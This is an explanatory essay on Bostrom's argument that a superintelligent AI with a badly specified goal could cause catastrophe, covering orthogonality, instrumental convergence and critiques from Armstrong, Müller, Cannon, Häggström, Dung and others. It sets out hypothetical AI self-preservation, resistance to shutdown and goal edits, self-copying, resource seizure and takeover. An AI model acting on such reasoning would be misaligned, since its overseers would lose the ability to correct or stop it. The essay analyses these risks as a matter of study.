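# Bostrom's argument about superintelligent AI with badly specified goals, and control as a problem of incentive design

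## What does Bostrom argue, and what do his terms mean?

Nick Bostrom is a Swedish philosopher who founded the Future of Humanity Institute at the University of Oxford and ran it until it closed in 2024. His best-known argument about artificial intelligence (AI) is that a machine much cleverer than any human could have almost any goal, and that almost any goal would give it reason to gather resources and protect itself. A mistake in setting the goal could therefore lead to human extinction, or to people permanently losing control of their future. Bostrom made this argument in a 2012 paper and a 2014 book, and philosophers, computer scientists and economists have disputed it ever since.

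### The vocabulary

Bostrom (2003), in *Ethical Issues in Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, defined a **superintelligence** as an intellect far better than the best human minds in practically every field, including scientific creativity, general wisdom and social skill. Deep Blue, the computer that beat the world chess champion in 1997, does not qualify because it could only play chess. Corporations and the scientific community don't qualify either. They can do things that no individual could, but they are too loosely joined to count as one intellect, and they do worse than a single person at many tasks. The definition does not depend on what the intellect is made of, so a computer or a dish of cultured brain tissue would qualify if it were intelligent enough.

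In *The Superintelligent Will*, Bostrom (2012) uses "intelligence" more narrowly than most people do, to mean skill at prediction, planning and choosing means to an end. It doesn't include kindness or good judgment about what is worth wanting. The legal philosopher John Danaher explains this choice in *Bostrom on Superintelligence (1)* (2014) with the example of someone whose great desire is to count all the blades of grass in the world. Many philosophers would call this person irrational, but an economist would not, as long as the person's wants form a consistent order and the person acts on them. Bostrom sides with the economist, and adds that an intelligent agent must also be very good at getting what it wants.

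In this literature, an **agent** is anything that chooses actions in pursuit of a goal. A **final goal** is something the agent wants for its own sake, and an **instrumental goal** is something it wants because it helps to achieve a final goal. For most people, filing a tax return is an instrumental goal, because not filing would cause trouble that interferes with nearly everything else they care about. "Wants" here refers to what a system's plans aim at, so a system can have goals without feeling anything.

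A **misspecified goal** is a goal, reward or instruction that leaves out or misstates something its designers care about. For example, if designers tell a cleaning robot to leave no visible dirt, it can satisfy the instruction by sweeping the dirt under the carpet.

An **existential risk** is a risk of human extinction or of the permanent, drastic loss of humanity's future prospects. A world in which everyone survives, but under a machine they can never overrule, could therefore count as an existential catastrophe. The **control problem** is how to ensure that a superintelligence does what its makers intend. It is hardest if the machine gains a **decisive strategic advantage**, a lead large enough for one agent to impose its will on all others.

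### The argument in outline

Bostrom spread his reasoning over many pages. Put in order, it has five premises and a conclusion:

1. Superintelligence is feasible.
2. A superintelligence could have almost any final goal. Bostrom calls this the **orthogonality thesis**: more or less any level of intelligence could go together with more or less any final goal.
3. Most final goals would give a superintelligence reason to gain resources and to remove threats to itself. This is the **instrumental convergence thesis**: a wide range of final goals give an agent reason to pursue the same few instrumental goals.
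4. Specifying a goal that is safe for a superintelligence to pursue is hard.
5. A superintelligence could prevail over human resistance.
6. So a superintelligence with a badly specified goal could bring about an existential catastrophe.

One of Bostrom's examples is a machine whose only final goal is to calculate the decimals of pi. Even without malice toward people, it would have a reason to take the metal, energy and land they use for other things, because it could build more computers and calculate more decimals. People might also switch it off, which would end the calculation. Bostrom writes in a footnote, "Human beings might constitute potential threats; they certainly constitute physical resources." Cooperating with people may be the best way to get more decimals while the machine depends on them, but its goal gives it no reason to spare them if it expects to get more decimals by destroying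 them.

The conclusion depends on every premise. If great intelligence made a machine benevolent, premise 2 would be false, and the machine would stop pursuing pi or at least wouldn't kill people to calculate it. Without premise 3, the machine would stay in its laboratory and calculate, and without premise 5, people would shut it down when it became a nuisance.

Under premise 2, a superintelligence could have almost any goal, including an excellent one, and Bostrom accepts that designers might by deliberate effort build a machine that values human welfare. Premise 4 is why this is not good news. He thinks it is probably technically easier to build a machine that values only the decimals of pi, because digits of pi are simple to define and count, unlike human welfare.

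Philosophically minded critics object least to the first premise. The programmer Maciej Cegłowski, who thinks the argument is a trap for clever people, listed the premises it needs in his 2016 talk *Superintelligence* (Idle Words). His list begins with the observation that thinking minds exist. If evolution could arrange matter so that it thinks, engineers may one day do the same. The argument as stated does not depend on how soon they do.

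### "Could" and "probably will"

The conclusion contains the word "could", which readers on both sides tend to overlook. Danaher stresses the same word in his account of final goals, where he writes that Bostrom supposes designers *could* give a superintelligence goals that stay fixed and override everything else. Bostrom says explicitly that the orthogonality thesis concerns which combinations of intelligence and goal are logically possible. It does not cover how easily an engineer could produce a given combination, or which combinations AI companies will produce.

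If the premises are true, an existential catastrophe is possible, and that may be reason enough for precautions, just as people insure houses that will probably never burn. Concluding that a catastrophe is probable requires stronger premises. Someone must build a superintelligence, the goal it ends up with must be unsafe, the machine must act on its reasons for seeking power, and the people who resist it must lose. If each of these four steps has a probability of 80 percent, given that the earlier ones have happened, the chance of all four is 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8, or about 41 percent. At 95 percent a step it is about 81 percent, and at 50 percent a step it is about 6 percent, so two people who accept the same six-line argument can differ more than tenfold in their estimates of the danger.

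Bostrom's wording has varied in strength. His 2012 paper closes by warning that nobody should "blithely assume" that a superintelligence will share the values people associate with wisdom, or that one with a harmless-sounding goal will leave human interests alone. His 2014 book has a chapter on whether doom is the default outcome, where he argues that existential catastrophe is a *plausible* default, a stronger claim than that it could happen but a weaker one than that it probably will.

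In a November 2026 interview, Paul Christiano, who heads the Alignment Research Center and recently joined OpenAI's board, put numbers on individual steps of the argument. According to *Paul Christiano* (Patel, 2026), he sees a one-in-three chance of a superintelligence able to overthrow the government within a year, if nobody slows down. He also thinks that no single approach now available has better than even odds of keeping such a system under control. The first figure bears on premises 1 and 5, and the second on premise 4. Neither is an estimate of the chance of catastrophe. Several approaches together might work better than any one alone, and Christiano hopes that AI systems will themselves work out a solution.

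### Where the argument came from

The argument starts with the British mathematician I. J. Good, who in 1965 imagined an "ultraintelligent" machine that could design machines better than itself. Those machines could design better ones still, in what he called an intelligence explosion. He wrote that the first such machine would be the last invention people ever needed to make, provided that it was docile enough to tell them how to keep it under control. The later literature is largely about that condition, which Good did not dwell on.

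By 2003 Bostrom had made part of the argument, writing that designers would have to choose a superintelligence's original motivations and that, because the machine might become unstoppably powerful, it was crucial that they choose human-friendly ones. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught American researcher who had been writing about "friendly" AI since about 2000, criticized the habit of attributing human motives to machines. In 2008 Yudkowsky gave the example of old science-fiction magazine covers on which a bug-eyed monster carries off a woman in a torn dress. The artist found the woman attractive and didn't consider whether a giant insect would.

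In the same year the American computer scientist Stephen Omohundro described what he called basic AI drives, including self-protection and acquiring resources. He used "drive" to mean a tendency that an advanced AI system will show unless its designers explicitly counteract it. Bostrom calls Omohundro's two papers on the subject pioneering and adopts the underlying idea, but he rejects the word "drive" because it suggests an urge. Nobody would say, for example, that a typical person has a drive to fill out a tax return.

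Bostrom's 2012 paper named the two theses and joined them. His 2014 book, *Superintelligence: Paths, Dangers, Strategies*, added the routes by which people might build a superintelligent machine, the idea of a decisive strategic advantage, and a long survey of control methods. Danaher found little difference between the paper and the book on the orthogonality thesis. The book had far more readers and became a *New York Times* best-seller, which The New Yorker's *The Philosopher of Doomsday* (2015) presented as somewhat surprising. Tom Ough's book *The Anti-Catastrophe League* (2025) credits Bostrom's institute with bringing the idea of superintelligent AI into serious academic study and the headquarters of the United Nations.

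### What Bostrom holds now

Bostrom has not withdrawn the argument. *The Man Who Proposed Simulation Theory Has a Dire Warning* (Al-Sibai, 2025) reports that he told a London newspaper in 2025 that the world seemed to be "on the track towards" artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people in all areas. According to the headline of a February 2026 interview, *Professor Nick Bostrom to Gulan* (Gulan Media, 2026), he observed that leading models are starting to become situationally aware, meaning that they can tell what they are and what circumstances they are in. He told Raskin, in *Interview with Nick Bostrom*, that it would have been better if his worries had all proved false, and that the difficulties researchers now have in giving AI systems the goals they intend are "an unfortunate vindication".

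Bostrom now asks a different question. In the working paper *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, Bostrom (2026) takes it as given that launching a superintelligence "entails substantial risk" and asks when people should do it anyway. He answers from the standpoint of people now alive, who will otherwise die of age and disease, and finds that even a high risk is often worth taking for them. He compares the launch to dangerous surgery for a fatal condition. He summarizes his advice as "swift to harbor, slow to berth", meaning that people should move quickly to the point where AGI is possible, then be ready to pause for months or perhaps a few years before deploying it fully. The pause belongs at the end because researchers can then test the actual system instead of guessing about it from weaker ones.

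Bostrom's view differs from that of Yudkowsky, who published *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* with Nate Soares in 2025 and wants a worldwide ban. Bostrom calls the pair "extremely pessimistic". He also thinks it far from certain that a superintelligence with the wrong goals would kill everybody. This separates extinction from loss of control, which the older argument tended to treat as the same outcome.

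It is less clear how far the 2026 paper, *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, expresses his considered opinion. The producers of a podcast, The Most Interesting Thing in AI's *AI Utopia or Catastrophe?* (2026), summarise him as believing that "we should keep building, even at the risk of annihilation." Bostrom himself is more guarded, and writes that the analysis does not by itself support any particular policy. His calculation excludes future generations, a major subject of his earlier work, and in a preface to the online version he warned that the paper leaves out other important factors. When readers objected in the LessWrong discussion of the paper, he replied that he would not argue that its moral standpoint is the correct one, or the one he would endorse all things considered. The fair reading is that he still accepts the premises, does not regard doom as nearly certain, and has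 not published a final verdict on how fast to develop superintelligence.

### Principals, agents and mechanisms

Bostrom's 2014 book borrows some of the terms economists use to discuss how to get others to do what one wants. A **principal** is a party that delegates a task. An **agent**, in the economists' sense, is the party that carries it out, with aims and knowledge of its own. When a homeowner hires a builder, the homeowner is the principal and the builder is the agent. The builder knows things the homeowner can't easily check, such as what is behind the plaster.

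A **mechanism** is a set of rules, designed to produce a chosen outcome, that fixes what each participant may do and what follows from each choice. Probably the oldest example is a parent dividing a cake between two greedy children. The parent wants each child to get half, so one child cuts and the other chooses. If the cutter divides the cake 60 to 40, the chooser takes the 60 and the cutter gets 40, so the cutter does best by cutting it in half. The rule works without making either child less greedy. A mechanism is **incentive compatible** when honesty and obedience are each participant's best choice, as they are here if both children like all parts of the cake equally.

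Suppose the children value the cake differently. The chooser loves icing, the cutter does not care about it, and the cutter knows both of these things. The cutter can make one small piece with all the icing and one large plain piece, and end up with the large one. Economists call the private facts about an agent (its preferences, abilities and knowledge) its **type**. The parent's rule worked when the children's types were simple, but it fails when the cutter knows something the parent did not allow for, even though the cutter follows the rule.

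When economists apply models of delegation to AI, they use **bias** to mean the distance between the AI's preferred action and the human's. If the human would set a thermostat at 20 degrees and the AI would set it at 23, the bias is 3 degrees.

Economists think these ideas are relevant to AI because anyone who gives an AI system a task is a principal, and the system is an agent whose goal may differ from the principal's and whose knowledge the principal often cannot check. A well-designed mechanism might then get a system with imperfect goals to behave well, by making good behavior the choice that best serves those goals.

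## Can a highly intelligent system have any goal at all?

The orthogonality thesis holds that no level of intelligence rules out any final goal. It contradicts the common assumption that a machine clever enough to outthink everybody would also be wise enough to behave well. In *Is an Intelligent Machine a Moral Machine?*, Myers and Everett describe this as an unspoken assumption about AI. The thesis takes its name from geometry, where orthogonal lines meet at a right angle. Bostrom imagines a graph with intelligence on one axis and final goals on the other. Each point is a possible agent, and one can move along either axis without moving along the other. The graph is only a loose picture, because goals have no natural order from low to high.

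Bostrom thinks this seems strange because people judge by the minds they know. The philosopher Hannah Arendt and the comedian Benny Hill had nearly identical brains, and their minds were very similar compared with the full range of possible minds, even though the two seem very different to us. Humans care about food, children and reputation because of their shared evolutionary history, but an artificial mind need not care about any of these.

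Bostrom limits the thesis to "more or less any" goal because there are exceptions. A very unintelligent system might not have enough memory to hold a complicated goal, and a mind that can modify itself and urgently wants to be stupid may not stay intelligent for long. Stuart Armstrong, in *General Purpose Intelligence*, writes that the thesis, "taken literally, is false". One of his counterexamples is the goal of proving a mathematical statement constructed so that a smarter version of the agent could not prove it. He therefore excludes goals that refer to the agent's own intelligence, and goals so complicated that the agent would need, say, five planets' worth of material to write them down. These exclusions barely weaken the argument for danger, since a goal like "calculate the decimals of pi" is short and does not mention intelligence.

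### Beliefs, desires and future Tuesdays

The Scottish philosopher David Hume held that beliefs alone cannot move anyone to act. Someone who believes that it is raining will take an umbrella only if she also wants to stay dry. If this view, called the Humean theory of motivation, is true, a superintelligence might come to believe that killing is wrong, but that belief would not stop it from killing unless it also wanted to avoid doing wrong.

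Hume's theory is disputed, so Bostrom gives three ways in which the orthogonality thesis could be true without it. First, a belief might have some motivating force of its own but be outweighed by a stronger desire, as often happens when a smoker believes she ought to quit but craves a cigarette. Second, a system might be highly intelligent without having the beliefs that would motivate it. Third, engineers might build a system with nothing like human beliefs and desires that still steers the world toward a goal. The second possibility is the weakest, because Bostrom defines a superintelligence as better than people in practically every field, presumably including ethics. It would therefore likely have the relevant beliefs, though a stronger desire could still outweigh them.

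Bostrom also has to answer philosophers who think some goals are irrational in themselves. Derek Parfit imagined a man who cares about his future pleasures and pains in the ordinary way, except for those on future Tuesdays, which he doesn't care about at all. He would rather suffer agony on a future Tuesday than the mildest pain on any other day, though when Tuesday comes, he minds the agony as much as anyone would. Parfit thought this preference irrational. Bostrom takes no position on that, but says the man need not be unintelligent. He could be very good at planning and bargaining, for example by finding a dentist who will treat him without anesthetic on a Tuesday for a lower price.

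This reply depends on Bostrom's narrow sense of "intelligence", and a critic could fairly say that he wins the argument partly by definition. But the definition picks out the ability that makes a machine dangerous, since one that plans very well could take over a power grid whether or not philosophers would call it rational.

### Armstrong's argument

Armstrong, who worked at Bostrom's institute, tried to show that minds with strange goals could actually exist. The simplest case he considers is the textbook rational agent, which scores each possible action by its expected utility:

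EU(a) = Σ P(o | a) × U(o)

Here P(o | a) is the probability of outcome o if the agent takes action a, U(o) is how much the agent values that outcome, and Σ means the agent adds up the results for all outcomes. Suppose a machine is deciding whether to clear a wood to build a paperclip factory. It predicts an 80 percent chance that the factory will make 1,000 paperclips and a 20 percent chance that it will make none. Clearing the wood destroys its 500 trees, while leaving it alone saves them but produces no paperclips. If the machine values only paperclips, clearing the wood scores 0.8 × 1,000 = 800 and leaving it scores 0, so it clears the wood. If it values only trees, clearing scores 0 and leaving scores 500, so it leaves the wood alone. The machine makes the same predictions and calculates scores the same way in both cases. The decision changes because U is different, and a programmer could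 replace U with almost anything.

Armstrong points out that the thesis is trivially true for a machine of this design. But many systems, including neural networks and people, have no separate U that someone could replace. For these, he argues first from the variety of human goals. People have been saints, serial killers and conceptual artists, and he reasons that if engineers can build a human-level AI at all, they could give one any goal that some human has had.

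Armstrong also argues from ideal agents such as AIXI, a mathematical model of an agent that maximizes whatever reward signal it receives better than any other agent could. Nobody can build AIXI, because no computer can carry out its calculations. Armstrong therefore imagines an agent like AIXI, with unlimited resources and some goal G, designing a practical machine to pursue G in the real world. If the agent succeeds, then a practical and highly intelligent machine with goal G is possible, even though the agent that designed it could never be built.

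Someone who thinks no efficient machine could have goal G must therefore believe that this designer would fail to build one. They must also believe that a human society with a million years, huge resources and a strong wish to build the machine would fail, and that no training or evolutionary pressure could ever produce such a machine. Armstrong finds these claims extraordinarily strong.

Denying that a highly intelligent machine could have some goal G leads to strong claims, but Armstrong's thought experiment doesn't prove that they are false. If no efficient machine could have goal G, the ideal designer would search for one and find nothing. Armstrong acknowledges that these claims all follow from the denial and merely illustrate how much it commits a person to. The argument usefully shifts the burden of proof to those who make the denial, since it is hard to think of a reason why a machine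 that can plan for trees could not plan for paperclips.

Two further arguments concern machines that people might build. The first starts from the fact that people will do things for pay or under threat without becoming less intelligent. Someone with a gun to her head will file papers or put sharks into tanks. Armstrong suggests building the threat into a machine with two parts. A simple part would check progress toward G and punish failure, and a clever part would have the goal of avoiding punishment. The second argument uses an oracle, a superintelligent AI that accurately answers questions about what would happen if someone took a given action. If engineers could build an oracle, they could attach it to an ordinary AI with goal G, which would ask about each possible action and choose the one that served G best. The combination would be a superintelligence with goal G. An objector could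 answer that a good enough oracle would refuse to help, but then it must be impossible to build one that simply answers questions.

Armstrong argues against two rival views. The first, "convergence", is that all superintelligences designed by people would end up with one of a small set of goals. The second, "incompleteness", is that there are large categories of goals that no such superintelligence could have. He argues that convergence is very unlikely because designers who expected it would try to prevent it, and it would have to happen despite all their efforts. He admits that his case against incompleteness is weaker.

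### Four claims under one name

In discussions of AI risk, people use "orthogonality" for at least four claims about a superintelligence with a harmful goal:

1. Such a mind is logically possible.
2. People could build one.
3. Building one is as easy as building a benevolent one.
4. Ordinary training is likely to produce one.

Bostrom's thesis is the first claim. Armstrong argues for the first and, more cautiously, for the second. *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, argues that readers go from thinking something is possible to thinking it is likely, and that the word "orthogonal" encourages this because many people take it to mean "uncorrelated". In the post's poll of forum readers on what the thesis implies, 14 of 16 said that intelligence and goals have no relationship or an extremely weak one. In a differently worded poll, 10 of 13 chose answers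 about theoretical possibility. The samples are tiny, but the results suggest that people who use the term disagree about what it means.

The first claim gives almost no information about the fourth, just as the fact that a keyboard can produce any string of letters doesn't mean typists are as likely to write "xqzvj" as "house". What an AI company builds depends on its engineers' aims and methods. Armstrong concedes that real designers will aim at a narrow target among the possible goals, and that for them the thesis is mainly a warning that high intelligence does not guarantee good goals.

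The third claim resembles what Eliezer Yudkowsky, in *Orthogonality Thesis*, calls the strong form of the thesis, that an intelligent agent pursuing a goal involves no difficulty beyond that of the goal itself. Yudkowsky imagines an alien who credibly offers people a million dollars' worth of new wealth for every paperclip they make. People would have no special trouble working out how to make a great many. The example shows that pursuing a pointless goal takes no peculiar kind of mind, but not how easily engineers could install one goal rather than another. Bostrom thinks simple goals would be easier to install than human values, and *A Tale of 2.5 Orthogonality Theses* points out that this is itself a relationship between intelligence and goals, though not a reassuring one. The same post also describes how human-friendly goals could have the advantage. For example, building an AI might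 at some stage require training it to respond in ways people can understand, or copying evolved brains might prove to be the practical route.

The argument that a superintelligence *could* cause a catastrophe depends only on the first two claims, and they need to hold only for some harmful goals. *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?* (2025) uses a suitably modest version, in which great intelligence does not guarantee that a system will have any particular final goal, such as human welfare or an aversion to power. Even if nine-tenths of all conceivable goals were impossible for a superintelligence, the danger would remain if the rest included a harmful goal that engineers might install, on purpose or by accident.

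The argument that catastrophe is *likely* needs the fourth claim or something close to it; the third claim is not enough. Putting salt in a cake is as easy as putting in sugar, but few cakes come out salty, because bakers want sugar and can taste the difference. Similarly, almost all AI developers want systems that will not wipe out the world. How reassuring this is depends on whether they can tell in time which goal they have given a system.

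### Does "intelligence" change its meaning?

The philosophers Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, accept both the orthogonality thesis and the claim that a superintelligence may come and may escape human control. But they think the two cannot be combined, because each is true only in its own sense of "intelligence". The claim about escaping control concerns *general* intelligence, the kind humans have, at a higher level. The orthogonality thesis concerns *instrumental* intelligence, which is skill at reaching a given goal.

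Müller and Cannon then test each sense of "intelligence" in both premises. If intelligence is general, it includes the ability to think about whether one's goals are any good. People who had grown up counting grains of sand could reflect on this and stop, so a superintelligence should be able to do so too. If intelligence is purely instrumental, they argue, it is not clear why the machine would be dangerous. A program that plays Go better than any human is harmless because it deals only with the board. To become a threat, it would have to step outside the game and realize, for example, that it cannot win if someone switches it off. Müller and Cannon think it is arbitrary to assume that a machine could realize this but not that some things are more important than winning at Go.

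The mathematician Olle Häggström (2021), in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction*, replied that there is a principle behind the line. He agrees that a superintelligence could reflect on its final goal and thinks it sometimes would. But it would need a standard to judge the goal by, and the standard it has is the goal itself. A machine that wants paperclips would decide whether to care about ecosystems instead by comparing how many paperclips each choice leads to, and would usually keep its original goal.

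Häggström treats the moral thoughts in the same way. The Go machine can consider the statement that killing everyone has negative utility, other things being equal. If "utility" means games won, the statement is false, and the machine will reject it just as it rejects the statement that the moon is made of green cheese. If the statement means that killing everyone would increase suffering, the machine can recognize that it is true without this affecting its goal.

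One of Müller and Cannon's own examples supports this reply. They contrast a foot soldier, who works out how to follow an order, with a general, who keeps asking what the problem is and may decide to lose a battle to win the war. The general thinks more broadly than the soldier, but nothing in the example makes her doubt that the war is worth winning. A machine could think that broadly without changing its final goal, and it would be very dangerous.

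The charge of double meaning therefore fails against Bostrom's argument, provided that "superintelligence" includes enough knowledge of the world to make plans in it. But Müller and Cannon have still found an assumption that needs defending, that the machine has a definite final goal to use as its standard. Häggström admits to some circularity here. When the biologist Patrik Lindenfors asked him why a paperclip machine could not rise above its narrow view, he answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal. He was assuming that stable final goals of this kind are possible.

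### Would a wise enough machine follow moral truth?

Moral realists believe that some things are right or wrong whatever anyone thinks. If they are correct, a superintelligence might discover moral truths as it discovers mathematical ones, see that paperclips are not worth a single life, and act accordingly. This objection has the longest philosophical history, and it would defeat the thesis if all its parts were true.

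Häggström gives the name "Moral Realism Tall Order" to the combination of three claims: there is an objectively true morality, any sufficiently intelligent agent can find out what it is, and any such agent that knows what morality requires will be moved to do it. The third claim is a strong form of what philosophers call moral internalism. Häggström is skeptical of the combination but concedes that, if true, it would overturn most of his reply to Müller and Cannon.

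Survey figures suggest that only a minority of metaethicists, the philosophers who study the nature of morality, accept or lean toward both moral realism and internalism. Leonard Dung's *Is superintelligence necessarily moral?* cites a 2020 survey in which about 65 percent of metaethicists accepted or leaned toward moral realism, about 41 percent toward internalism, and about 45 percent toward the opposite of internalism. If views on realism and internalism were unrelated, about 0.65 × 0.41, or 27 percent, would hold both. The true share is probably lower because, as Dung notes, realists are more likely to reject internalism. Many internalists also hold a weaker version, on which moral judgments motivate people who are psychologically normal or practically rational, and a machine might be neither.

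Dung argues that even the strong version would not make a superintelligence safe. His example is the amoralist, a person who understands moral theory perfectly and is unmoved by it. A professor might write excellent papers on ethics, for instance, and feel no reluctance to cheat her students. Strong internalists don't usually deny that such people exist. They say that when the professor calls cheating wrong, she is not making a genuine moral judgment, because a genuine one would move her. They can say the same of a machine that says "killing is wrong" and then kills everyone. Their theory only tells us how to describe such a machine, so a superintelligence could still be dangerous even if the theory is true.

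A moral realist could reply that a machine without moral judgment is missing some knowledge and so is not superintelligent. Bostrom answers that an agent might have flawless instrumental reasoning yet lack whatever faculty is needed to grasp moral facts fully. People could then refuse to call it superintelligent, but it would be just as powerful.

Even a machine that follows the true morality, as the realist hopes, is safe for people only if that morality favors their survival. Häggström recalls Bostrom's point in his 2014 book that if pleasure were the only good, a moral machine would have reason to turn all available matter, including human bodies, into whatever produces the most pleasure per kilogram. Bostrom suggested a compromise in which people keep the Milky Way and the other galaxies are used to produce pleasure.

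Häggström concludes that people should give the Tall Order some probability and lower their estimate of the danger accordingly. Suppose someone thinks the danger is 10 percent if the Tall Order is false, gives it a 20 percent chance of being true, and assumes that true morality would spare humanity. Their overall estimate then falls to 8 percent. The objection should therefore reduce worry somewhat, but it is a poor reason to skip precautions.

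### Untidy goals and changing goals

In an earlier review, *Challenges to the Omohundro–Bostrom framework for AI motivations*, Häggström (2018) tested Bostrom's two theses against four challenges. Three were moral realism, goals that refer to themselves, such as the wish to be stupid, and the messiness of human motives. The other came from the physicist Max Tegmark, who doubts that anyone can define a goal that keeps its meaning as a machine's understanding of physics improves. A machine built to save souls, for instance, would not know what to do if it concluded that there were none. Häggström judged the criticisms "far from conclusive" but thought they called for caution about predictions based on the theory.

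Human motives are probably the most awkward of the four for Bostrom. People are the only highly intelligent agents whose goals anyone has studied for long, and they don't fit the model well. They want many conflicting things, they change their minds about what matters, and it is debatable whether they have final goals at all. Bostrom suggests that people let their values drift partly because they don't know exactly what those values are. Häggström calls this confusion, and thinks a superintelligence would know what it wants.

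Dung offers two other replies. The first counts only basic biological drives as human final goals, since people do not revise their goal of eating or breathing. This is unconvincing, because hunger strikers stop eating for the sake of something they have come to believe in. The second reply, which is better, is that people may be unlike AI systems, whose final goals seem to come from a training process separate from their own reasoning. If a superintelligence had motives as untidy as a person's, its goals might well change as it reflected. They could change for the worse as easily as for the better, so this would make its behavior harder to predict without making it safe.

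An AI might also change its goals for strategic reasons. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020), in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function*, describe a paperclip machine whose programmers are considering switching it off. They would not believe a promise to look after them, so the machine rewrites its goal to give equal weight to paperclips and to what the programmers want, and lets them inspect the result. It does this because it will make more paperclips with a mixed goal than if it is switched off. Miller and colleagues distinguish a strong thesis, that nearly any goal can go with any level of intelligence in every environment, from a weak one, that each such pair is possible in some environment. Their example counts against only the strong thesis. A machine with no serious rivals has no need to bargain and can keep its original goal. Among many equally powerful rivals, the survivors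 might all end up with nearly the same goal, but that goal would be suited to surviving the competition. Miller and colleagues add that nothing in their analysis weakens the case for risk.

Recent papers have revisited whether intelligence and values can be separated. *Unsocial Intelligence* (2024) objects that engineers who adopt the instrumental definition of intelligence will build machines that optimize their designers' goals and cannot question them. It proposes instead building intelligent agents that can dissent about final goals. *Architectural Wisdom* (2026) keeps the narrow definition and uses "wisdom" for the ability to ask whether a goal is worth pursuing, which designers would have to add as a separate layer. The two papers disagree mainly about what the word "intelligence" should cover. Both allow that engineers could build a system without the ability to question its goals,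 and Bostrom's argument requires only that possibility.

*The Evolutionary Origin of Values* (2026) challenges the argument more directly, calling paperclip scenarios "highly unrealistic" because they assume an absolute separation of intelligence from values. Perception, learning and reasoning evolved together with an organism's needs, so what an organism learns depends on what it must do to survive and flourish. Dung discusses a related suggestion by the philosopher Peter Railton that learning to respond to evidence and learning to respond to moral considerations may depend on each other. If so, a system trained to be highly intelligent might become moral by default.

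These are empirical hypotheses, and they bear on what people can build and what training is likely to produce. The evolutionary one gives limited comfort, since a tiger's intelligence also comes with values, and they do not protect the deer. Railton's would give more if it were true, but Dung replies that a system can understand morality without caring about it. He cites reinforcement learning as evidence, in which a system learns by trial and error to earn a numerical reward. Engineers can choose almost any reward, including a pointless one, and train a system to become excellent at earning it, which is roughly what one would expect if the orthogonality thesis were true. His examples include systems that play video games, and he leaves open whether engineers could also use almost any reward to train a superintelligence with broad competence. If they could not, the range of goals it might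 have would be smaller than Bostrom supposes.

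## Why would systems with different goals seek power and survival?

Bostrom thinks people could predict some of a superintelligence's instrumental goals even if it could have almost any final goal, because a few things are useful for nearly every purpose. Money is a familiar example. Almost anyone who won the lottery would cash the ticket, whether they wanted to spend the prize on a yacht, a church or a stamp collection.

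The instrumental convergence thesis contains two claims. The first is that certain things, such as resources, would raise an agent's chances of achieving its final goal across a wide range of goals and situations. The second is that many intelligent agents are therefore likely to pursue those things. Most of the recent debate is about whether the second claim follows from the first.

Omohundro illustrated his basic AI drives with a robot that only wants to win at chess. He argued that unless its designers took special care, it would stop people from turning it off, break into other computers to copy itself, and take resources without regard for anyone's safety. He thought advanced systems would tend to improve themselves, make consistent choices as economic rationality requires, protect their goals and their existence, and gather resources and use them efficiently. They would also tend to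 avoid fooling themselves. The chess robot could edit its records to show a million victories, but that would not win any games, so it would have a reason to protect the records from tampering.

### Bostrom's five goals

Bostrom's own list has five items, beginning with self-preservation, and he grants exceptions to each. A machine whose goal is to compute digits of pi will compute more of them if it is still running next year, so it has a reason to keep running even if its designers gave it no fear of death. A machine that can finish its task today has no such reason. A program that can copy itself also has little reason to protect any one copy, provided that the others have the same goal.

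Bostrom thinks that, for a software agent, keeping its final goals is in a sense more fundamental than survival. If someone edited the pi-calculating machine so that its goal became writing poetry, it would survive but calculate few digits. Judged by its present goal, that is nearly as bad as shutdown, so it has a reason to prevent the edit. It would still change its instrumental goals whenever it found a better method.

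An agent may still gain by changing its final goals if others can see them, as Miller and colleagues' paperclip machine did to avoid being switched off. An agent might also want to become a different kind of agent, such as a compassionate one, or might delete part of its goal that uses a lot of memory and will almost never affect a decision. People sometimes knowingly change their goals too. Someone who doesn't much like children may decide to have one, expecting to love the child for its own sake.

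Better reasoning usually leads to better decisions, so many agents would have a reason to make themselves more intelligent. But intelligence takes resources, and some agents need little of it. Bostrom's example is the sea squirt larva, which digests part of its brain, which it no longer needs, after attaching itself permanently to a rock. An agent with reliable expert advisers may need little knowledge of its own, and one that never gambles can tolerate inconsistent beliefs that a bookmaker could exploit. The reason to become more intelligent is strongest for an agent that has a nearly limitless goal and might become the first superintelligence, because that could let it shape the whole future.

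Better technology also helps with most goals, because it lets an agent get more of what it wants from the same materials. Whether a technology counts as better depends on whose goals it serves. Mechanized looms made textile production more efficient, but handloom weavers who expected to lose their trade had good reason to oppose them. Bostrom thinks a superintelligence without rivals would want most technologies that give it more control over the physical world, including self-replicating spacecraft. But it might not develop a technology that it had no use for or that could threaten its stability, just as a world government might avoid inventing weapons that rebels could use.

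The last item, resources, matters most for the argument about human extinction, because people use resources and are made of them. Bostrom argues that a machine could have reason to acquire vast resources even without the desire for status that partly drives people to accumulate wealth. With advanced technology, it could turn matter and energy into almost anything it might want, such as faster computers, backups or defenses. It could also acquire distant resources with little effort, because a single self-copying spacecraft could start the settlement of much of the observable universe. Even a machine that cared only about its home planet could use those resources, for instance to build computers to work out how best to run the planet.

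An agent with a small goal may still keep acquiring resources. Bostrom imagines an agent whose only goal is to make 32 paperclips. After making them, it cannot be certain that it counted correctly or that every paperclip meets the specifications, so it checks. Suppose there is a 1 percent chance that something is wrong, and each round of checking and fixing halves that chance. The first round raises the chance of success from 99 to 99.5 percent, and the second to 99.75 percent. The gains shrink but never reach zero, and the agent has no other goal to pursue, so it goes on checking and acquiring more resources to check with.

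As Bostrom notes, the example works only if the rounds have no downside that matters to the agent. If each round set the agent back by the equivalent of a tenth of a percentage point, the third round would still be worthwhile, because it gains 0.125 points. The fourth would gain only about 0.06 points, so the agent would stop after the third.

Bostrom also limits the claim about unlimited resources to a machine that faces no serious rivals. Rivals of similar power may have already taken everything within an agent's reach, or the agent may lose more than it gains by expanding. He admits that such competition could change the reasons on his list in important ways that nobody fully understands. His examples are therefore a poor fit for a world with many evenly matched AI systems.

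### A mathematical version

The examples do not show whether most goals favor survival or only the ones that come to mind. Turner, Smith and colleagues (2019) tried to answer that question with a proof in *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*.

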